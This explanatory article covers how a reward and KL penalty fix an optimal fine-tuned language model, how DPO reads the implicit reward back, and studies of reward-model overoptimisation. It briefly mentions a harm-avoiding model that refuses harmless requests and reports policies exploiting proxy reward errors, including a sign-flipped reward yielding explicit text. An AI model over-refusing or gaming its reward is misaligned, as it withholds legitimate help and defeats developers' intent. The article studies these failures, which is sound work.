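# Turning a reward into a fine-tuned language model, and reading the reward back

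## The models, the reward and the penalty

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned to predict text. In one common form, developers give each of the model's responses a score, called the reward, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Researchers at OpenAI described this method for language models in 2019, and variants of it are now standard in building chat assistants.

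The reward and the penalty together determine which model is best, and a short formula gives that model's probabilities. The formula can also be inverted to take a model's probabilities before and after fine-tuning and give a reward for which the fine-tuned model would be best. Several methods for training, steering and inspecting language models use this two-way conversion.

### The probability of a response

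A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the part of the response that exists so far, the network computes a list of numbers, the hidden representation, and multiplies it by a matrix to obtain one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to one. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y_1 to y_T, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

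π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) × π(y_2|x, y_1) × … × π(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

Such products shrink quickly. If each of 200 tokens has probability one half, the response has a probability of about 6 × 10^(−61), which is below the smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold. Its natural logarithm, about −139, fits easily. Logarithms also turn the product into a sum over tokens and let us compare two models by subtraction.

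In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the term to text. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The copy is usually made just before training on the reward, after the model has learned to imitate good example responses, a step most developers do first. The fine-tuned model is π_θ, where θ stands for its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network. The parameter update is θ − θ_0, where θ_0 stands for the reference model's weights.

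### A reward fitted to comparisons

For some tasks a program can compute the reward, for instance by checking the answer to a sum. No program can check whether a summary is good, so developers fit an explicit reward model to human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble giving consistent grades on an absolute scale, and instead asked them to pick the best of four responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They had people rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

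The reward model is a language model with a different last step. Ouyang and colleagues removed the final matrix, which produces a score for every token, and trained the network to output a single number r(x,y). The usual replacement is a linear head, a list of weights that the network multiplies with the hidden representation at the end of the response. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started this head from random values and the rest of the network from the weights of a trained language model.

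To connect these numbers to human choices, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone in this literature uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and also underlies chess ratings. It gives the probability that a person prefers y_1 to y_2 as

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = e^r(x,y_1) / (e^r(x,y_1) + e^r(x,y_2)) = σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. The formula leaves room for disagreement, and it has to, because the labelers whom Ouyang and colleagues had trained agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

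Fitting means choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The training procedure does this by minimising the average of the loss −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the response the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. This loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair it ranks wrongly by one point. Developers commonly go through the comparisons only once because further passes risk overfitting, according to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

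The formula contains only the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt, and −40 to the reward of every response to another, leaves each predicted choice unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't determine how rewards for different prompts relate. Developers usually shift the whole scale by a single constant, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they set the average reward of their human-written demonstrations to zero, but this doesn't determine the separate offset for each prompt.

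These offsets can carry useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 1,512 human-rated responses to 378 prompts, with helpfulness scored from 0 to 4. With each of six reward models, they picked the top 30 percent of the whole pool. Then they subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, which preserves the ranking within each prompt, and picked again. Between 23 and 50 percent of the selection changed, and its average helpfulness fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest losses occurred with reward models trained on pairwise comparisons. The offsets were therefore informative even where the fitting procedure did not determine them, presumably because the network had learned the information incidentally. This information matters for filtering a dataset but not for converting between rewards and models,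 which works one prompt at a time.

### The log-ratio and the KL penalty

The log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same response. It is positive if fine-tuning made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely.

Take a question to which only two responses are possible: A, a confident guess, and B, an admission of not knowing.

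| Response | Reference model | Fine-tuned model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (guess) | 0.90 | 0.70 | log(0.70/0.90) = −0.25 |
| B (admission) | 0.10 | 0.30 | log(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 |

The fine-tuned model still guesses more often than not, but B has by far the larger log-ratio. The log-ratio measures how much fine-tuning changed a response's probability, so a response can have a high log-ratio and still be improbable.

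The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the fine-tuned model. In the example it is 0.70 × (−0.25) + 0.30 × 1.10, or about 0.15. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. It serves as a distance, although it is not symmetric. Averaging over the reference model's responses, with the ratio inverted, gives about 0.12. In the first direction, a fine-tuned model that stopped guessing altogether would have a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, which is large but finite. If the reference model had given B a probability of zero, any use of B by the fine-tuned model would make the divergence infinite.

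A real model has too many possible responses to sum over. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes the simplest substitute, which is to sample a response from the model in training and add up the log-ratios of its tokens. The average over many samples approaches the true value.

Penalised fine-tuning seeks the policy with the highest expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose B earns a reward of 1 and A earns nothing. With β = 1, the reference model scores 0.10, the fine-tuned model in the table scores 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, and a model that always answers B scores 1 − 2.30 = −1.30. A modest shift towards B therefore raises the score, but a complete shift lowers it. With β = 0.1, the penalty is smaller and the same three models score 0.10, 0.28 and 0.77, so the complete shift scores highest.

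Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety in the responses and to keep the policy producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate. In their experiments on writing style, the human labelers judged style alone, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference model, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

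The KL penalty has since become less common. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, lists recipes from 2026 that omit it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. These recipes train models to use tools over many steps, often with rewards that a program can verify and that are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The conversion assumes that training balances a reward against a KL penalty, which is not literally true of models like these.

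The optimisation is usually done by policy-gradient training, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in detail. The model generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. For each response, the algorithm computes the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the response's log-probability fastest. It moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the score, or in the opposite direction if the score is negative. Most versions first subtract a baseline, such as the average score of other responses to the same prompt, so that a response gains probability only if it scores above the baseline. A baseline that depends only on the prompt makes the steps less erratic without changing their average, so here too a prompt's offset has no effect on the average step. The penalty is usually applied by subtracting β times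 the log-ratio from each response's score. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that differentiating the sampled log-ratio directly, as a separate term of the loss, gives a gradient that averages to zero and so does not pull the model towards the reference model.

### Two conversions and three objects

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for turning a reward into a fine-tuned model and for recovering a reward from a fine-tuned model and its reference model. To get the model, one multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of the response's reward divided by β, then rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The result is the optimal policy, assuming every probability can be set freely. To recover a reward, one multiplies the log-ratio of each response by β. The result, called the implicit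 reward, is the only reward, up to an offset for each prompt, for which the fine-tuned model is optimal.

The informal phrase "what fine-tuning added" can mean a change in weights, a change in response probabilities, or a reward.

The parameter update is the change in weights, one number for each weight. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured it by comparing published checkpoints of the same model from before and after a stage of training. Reinforcement learning and related preference training left between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights unchanged, where differences of up to 0.00001 count as no change. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses, left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. However, the size of the update is a poor guide to its effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept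 86 percent of its weights through more than 8,000 steps of large-scale reinforcement learning.

A model's weights determine its probabilities, but different weights can produce the same probabilities. For example, swapping two units inside a layer, together with all their connections, changes many weights but no probabilities. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, found a related difference between weights and probabilities late in the initial training of the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints. The squared distance that the weights had travelled grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the KL divergence grew only with about the 0.2 power of that number. Doubling the number of steps therefore increased the KL divergence by about 15 percent.

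A reward assigns a number to each response, and the numbers need not sum to a fixed total. It implies a particular model only once someone fixes a reference model and a β, and even then many rewards imply the same model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Doubling both the reward and β also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it just doubles the quantity to maximise.

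In the other direction, one can compute a log-ratio for any two models that give every response a nonzero probability, whatever makes the models differ. Kishino and colleagues compared 66 fine-tuned models with their base models on a fixed set of 10,000 texts and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte. For 50 popular models, storing the weights at 8-bit precision to save memory produced a median divergence of 0.44. The second conversion would return a reward for these compressed models too, even though the compression involved no reward.

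## From a reward to the best fine-tuned model, 2017 to 2022

The formula for the optimal policy comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system over time. In work published in 2017, researchers at Google Brain and several universities applied it to neural networks that generate sequences, and OpenAI applied it to text in 2019. The formula gives the best model for any reward, including a mistaken one. Reward models make mistakes, and in 2022 OpenAI researchers measured what happens as a policy is optimised harder against them.

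### From control theory to text

Todorov's 2006 paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* considers a system that moves at random among a finite set of states, with a known probability for each move. The controller changes these probabilities directly, instead of choosing from a set of actions as in standard models of control. It multiplies the probability of moving to state j by e^(u_j), so u_j is the log-ratio of the new probability to the old one. It incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones, plus a penalty in each state until it reaches a goal.

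This penalty makes the problem much easier to solve. Todorov proved that the best probability of moving to a state is its original probability times e^(−v), rescaled so the probabilities sum to one, where v is the lowest total cost from that state onward. Replacing costs with rewards gives the optimal policy for β = 1.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, reached a similar exponential form when working on the reverse problem of inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Many policies fit the same record of behaviour, so they chose the most random policy that reproduced certain averages of the record. Rewarding randomness amounts to penalising the KL divergence from a reference that gives every action the same probability. For text, that reference would be a model that picks tokens uniformly at random.

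*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used a trained network as the reference. The network first learned to continue melodies from 30,000 songs. A second stage of training rewarded it for following rules of music theory and penalised it for diverging from a frozen copy of the original. In the original network's melodies, 63 percent of notes belonged to excessively repeated passages. After the second stage almost none did, and listeners preferred the new melodies. Jaques and colleagues also trained a network on the rules alone, with no penalty. The frozen copy gave this network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what it would give to random choices among the 38 possible actions, so the network had lost nearly everything it had learned from real songs.

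A second experiment, on strings of characters that encode molecules, went less well. The network learned to score highly by writing long chains of carbon atoms, and the authors had to add special penalties to stop it. Even then it tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and a standard measure of how drug-like they were fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because carbon was already common in the original network's output.

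Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and replaced the hand-written rules with a reward fitted to human comparisons. They gave the formula for the optimal policy and used it to check how close their training came to the best possible result.

### The formula and its proof

Fix a prompt x and write π(y) for π(y|x). Penalised fine-tuning maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

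where both sums run over all possible responses. Taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), the bracket equals the logarithm of π(y) divided by π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β). The whole sum now resembles a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not sum to one. Their sum is

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)

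and dividing by it produces proper probabilities:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Putting Z(x) π*(y) in place of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) in the bracket gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

where KL(π ‖ π*) is the KL divergence of π from π* instead of from the reference model. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative. To see this, take the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, set t = π*(y)/π(y) and average over π: the left side becomes −KL(π ‖ π*) and the right side is at most zero. Equality holds only if the two policies agree. So π* is the one best policy, and its score is β log Z(x).

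The reference model, the reward and β therefore fix a target before training begins, and training moves the model toward it. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, point out that the choice of training algorithm affects how close the model gets to the target but doesn't change the target itself. The proof assumes, however, that training can set every probability freely, which may not be possible for a network with a limited set of weights.

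At the optimum, the reward minus β times the log-ratio equals β log Z(x) for every response. If this difference were higher for one response than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would raise the score. Solving this equation for the reward gives the inverse conversion, published in 2023.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt allows three responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. For β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. These add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing by Z gives 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The table shows the optimal policy for this and other values of β.

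| | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of first response (reward 0) | 0.500 | 0.465 | 0.179 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Probability of second response (reward 1) | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.292 | 0.163 | 0.000 |
| Probability of third response (reward 2) | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.529 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 1.61 |

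For β = 1, the best score is log 2.793, or 1.03. The reference model scores 0.70, and a policy that always gives the third response scores 2 − log 5, or 0.39. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 1.03 here. The second response has a reward of 1, so it loses a little probability even though its reward is above the reference model's average of 0.70.

As β grows, e^(r/β) approaches 1 for every response, so the optimal policy approaches the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of the highest-reward response approaches 1. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the probability is split among them in the same proportions as under the reference model.

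If the reference model gives a response probability zero, the best fine-tuned model does too, however high the reward, because the formula multiplies zero by a finite number. Todorov built the same restriction into the control problem. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a high enough reward can make any response from a language model likely, but less likely responses need higher rewards. If one response is 10^20 times less likely than another under the reference model, its reward must be about 46β higher for the two to be equally likely after fine-tuning, since the natural logarithm of 10^20 is about 46.

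With the values of β that developers use, the formula can change relative probabilities by very large factors. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's responses, and set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. If one summary scores a standard deviation higher than another, the formula multiplies its relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000, for news articles and by about 3 × 10^14 for Reddit posts. Whole summaries also differ greatly in probability before fine-tuning. If two 75-token summaries have typical token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the first is already about 870,000 times as likely as the second.

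### How close training gets

The target can't be computed exactly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over all responses. In one of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^113 different continuations. They estimated the average reward of the optimal policy by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β). The reward came from a classifier of positive and negative reviews, so they knew it exactly. After training on two million continuations, the policy still fell well short of the optimum for its KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate only works for modest divergences, because at larger ones the responses that carry most of the weight are too rare among the reference model's samples.

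Policy-gradient training has a related difficulty, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model samples that response. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues showed this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), with an experiment small enough to calculate exactly. They trained a small model to complete the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens and rewarded it for avoiding toxic text. The total probability of completions containing words from a list of mostly swear words fell quickly at first, then hardly at all. When they trained a second model to find low-reward completions and lowered the probability of those too, this total kept falling. The average reward was nearly the same either way, so a model can look close to its target on average and still be far from it on rare, bad responses.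 The main version of the experiment had no KL penalty, but adding one does not remove the dependence on sampling.

Training can also miss good responses. The optimal policy keeps the reference model's proportions among responses with equal rewards, but models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning often converge on one kind of successful response and rarely produce others. In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of a series on treating language models as predictors, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss this as a systematic departure from the theory. One example is a model trained to avoid harm that refuses even harmless requests.

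### The reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) gave another interpretation of the formula for π*, as an instance of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood, which is how probable a hypothesis makes the evidence, and then rescales the result. In the formula, the reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the likelihood, and dividing by Z(x) is the rescaling.

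In the example with three responses, subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged and makes e^r equal to 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Suppose these are the probabilities that a reviewer approves each response. If we draw responses from the reference model and keep only those the reviewer approves, we keep about 38 percent. Of these, 17.9 percent are the first response, 29.2 percent the second and 52.9 percent the third. These are exactly the fine-tuned model's probabilities for β = 1, so the fine-tuned model is the reference model conditioned on approval.

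Halving β squares the approval probabilities, as if each response had to pass two independent reviews. A β of 0.02 would correspond to fifty reviews. A reader of Hubinger and colleagues raised this as a doubt about the Bayesian view, since penalties in practice may be so weak that training counts each piece of evidence fifty times.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian view to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward alone leads to what they call distribution collapse, in which the model produces only the highest-scoring text. They regard this as a flaw in the objective because it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect training. They say one should first define the desired distribution of text and then choose a method for approximating it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is one such method, and others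 have no equivalent in reinforcement learning.

Some alignment researchers replied in online discussion that people often do want the single best answer. Someone who asks for the solution to an equation has no use for a range of answers weighted by plausibility. Someone who wants ten different story ideas could reward variety directly, such as by asking for the best idea given the nine already on the list. On this view, closeness to the original model has no value in itself, and the penalty is a practical way to keep the model exploring and stop it from changing faster than the reward model can follow.

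Defenders of the Bayesian view answered that good feedback may never be available for some tasks, such as telling the truth about questions that people can't check. For those tasks, they said, staying close to existing text protects against optimising bad feedback. They also argued that if the purpose of a model is to predict, conditioning it on evidence is the right operation in principle.

The disagreement is largely about how far to trust the reward. If a reward ranked every response correctly and the user wanted one answer, a very small β would be best. The Bayesian view has its own difficulty, because a reward fitted to comparisons need not be the logarithm of any meaningful probability. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of rewarding images that people find beautiful. The result might correspond to a more beautiful world or to one that someone arranged to please the rater. They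 suggest asking people for the probability that a response has some property and using its logarithm as the reward. Failing that, they recommend a bounded reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^(R/β).

### Optimising a mistaken reward

The KL penalty is better at keeping a model's text fluent than at keeping the model to what its developer intended. Ziegler and colleagues report that a coding error at OpenAI once reversed the sign of the reward while training still pulled the model towards natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. This behavior follows from the formula, which for the reward −r multiplies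 the reference model's probabilities by e^(−r/β).

Most errors in a reward are subtler. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of such errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments at every step would have been expensive, so they replaced the human labelers with a reward model with 6 billion weights and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90 percent of the labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

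They optimised with reinforcement learning, mostly without an explicit KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, they found

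- best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (a − b log d)

For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value when the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the decline is slower, and the reward returns to its starting value when the divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold very close to the reference model, where its slope would be infinite.

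The square root follows from the formula for the optimal policy if the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then log Z = μ/β + σ²/(2β²). The optimal policy has an average reward of μ + σ²/β and a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so its gain in reward is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. A divergence of 2 allows a gain of two standard deviations, and a divergence of 8 allows a gain of four. This applies to the reward that the policy optimises, and the proxy scores in the experiments eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

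Larger proxies did better, mainly because b fell smoothly as their size increased. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of any size hardly beat chance. A policy with 6 billion weights started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty brought no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early. At a given divergence, policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score but no higher gold reward. The theory predicts the higher proxy score, because no policy at the same divergence from the reference model can earn more of the optimised reward than π*, but it makes no prediction about the gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

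Simple noise can't explain the decline. If the gold reward is normally distributed and the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise of the same variance, then half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The paper attributes the fall mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should then help. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b d log k to the final gold reward.

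The experiment leaves out errors by the human judges, which can be large. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser, and labelers preferred its output to human-written reference summaries 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles. The model mostly copied whole sentences. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the reference summaries about as often. Copying is easy to check for, and the researchers suspect that some labelers relied on it as a shortcut. If so, a reward that matched the labelers' judgment perfectly would still be wrong.

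*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits how often GPT-4 prefers the responses of models trained this way, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Rare but extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some errors in the reward can make the KL penalty completely ineffective. It splits the proxy reward into the true value of a response and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed on the reference model's responses, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily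 close to zero. When the error causes the heavy tail, these policies may have no higher true value than the reference model.

The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. If c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the policy produces such an extreme response once in 100,000 times. The KL divergence is then only about 0.00015 if the reference model exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t², but about 10 if that probability is e^(−t).

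The formula for the optimal policy also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Z(x), the average of e^(r/β) under the reference model, is then infinite for every β. No optimal policy exists, because a policy can always improve its score by giving more probability to rarer responses with more extreme reward errors. Real models have finitely many responses of limited length, so Z(x) stays finite, but a few rare responses with extreme rewards could still make up most of it.

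Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper bound. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed shows that these conditions need not hold in practice. Independence is the doubtful condition, because a proxy that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the response, and these errors can grow as quality declines.

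The available evidence suggests that extreme errors are uncommon in ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so it could not be used to exploit the reward at a low KL divergence. They tested only two reward models, and note that a light-tailed total score is evidence of a light-tailed error but not proof. A bounded reward cannot have heavy tails, and even where heavy tails exist, training may not find the policies that exploit them.

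### How far to optimise

The amount of comparison data also limits how far optimisation is worth pushing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the limit in a simplified model where the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

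σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The part with K is the square-root law. The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

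The KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller divergence wastes information in the data, and with a larger one the model may exploit the proxy's errors. More data also brings slowly diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from 100,000 to a million comparisons raises the limit by only about 9 percent.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The square root of the logarithm of M accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. It fitted better than growth proportional to M or to its square root, and it also held when the labels were noisy. The rule gives a growth rate but not a target divergence, because p is an idealised measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts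 and has no direct counterpart in a real dataset. So developers still have to find the peak for their own reward model by checking the policy's responses against fresh judgments during training.

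## Reading the reward back from two models, 2023

Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published the inverse conversion in 2023 and used it to train language models on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The conversion produces a reward from any two models, but whether this is the reward the developers trained on depends on how the training went.

### Solving for the reward

Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

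r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a given prompt.

In the earlier example with three responses and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the log-ratios for β = 1 are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Adding log Z, which is 1.027, to each gives the original rewards.

Someone with only the two models can compute the log-ratios but not Z(x), because the sum that defines Z(x) contains the reward. From the log-ratios, they can tell that each response is worth one point more than the one before, but not whether the rewards were 0, 1 and 2 or 10, 11 and 12.

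Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that equals β times a log-ratio. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives that reward. To see that it is the only one, suppose the implicit rewards of two models π and π′ differed by f(x). Then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) times e^(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the factor must be 1 and f(x) must be zero. An implicit reward can therefore express any preferences that an explicit reward model can, provided every probability can be set freely.

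### Direct preference optimization

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't require Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between the two rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels when one substitutes the inverse formula for both:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(β log(π*(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_1|x)) − β log(π*(y_2|x) / π_ref(y_2|x)))

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, puts the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

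−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

This is the loss for fitting an explicit reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the network's output. DPO needs no second stage, because the model is already the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. It also doesn't need to generate new responses, because it only computes the probabilities of responses already in the dataset. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses.

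At the start of training, the two models assign the same probabilities, so all log-ratios are zero and every comparison has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the paper's default, the model must increase the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's by a factor of about 22,000 before the predicted probability of the human choice reaches 0.73.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response, y_w, and lowers that of the rejected one, y_l. The size of the step is proportional to σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). This factor is 0.73 when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by one point and 0.27 when it ranks the pair correctly by one point. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

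DPO fits the change from the reference model, so a pair can have a low loss even though the model still favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 3,000 times as likely as the preferred one, the preferred response has a reward 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy shifts the balance by a factor of e^5, or about 150, which leaves the rejected response about 20 times as likely. The optimal policy for RLHF also favours the worse response here, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, so the problem lies in the objective that both methods share. To correct it, they add constraints that push the model to give the preferred response the higher probability. They also conclude from such cases that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough, but the equivalence doesn't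 depend on this, because Z(x) cancels whichever response the policy favours.

### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. They compared it mainly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy-gradient algorithm that most RLHF projects used at the time.

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. A GPT-2 model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 opening fragments, and ranking each set of four by the classifier's scores gave six comparisons. In 22 training runs with different methods and settings, the researchers measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. Both methods aim for the same optimal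 policies, which have the highest possible reward at a given divergence, so PPO must not have reached them.

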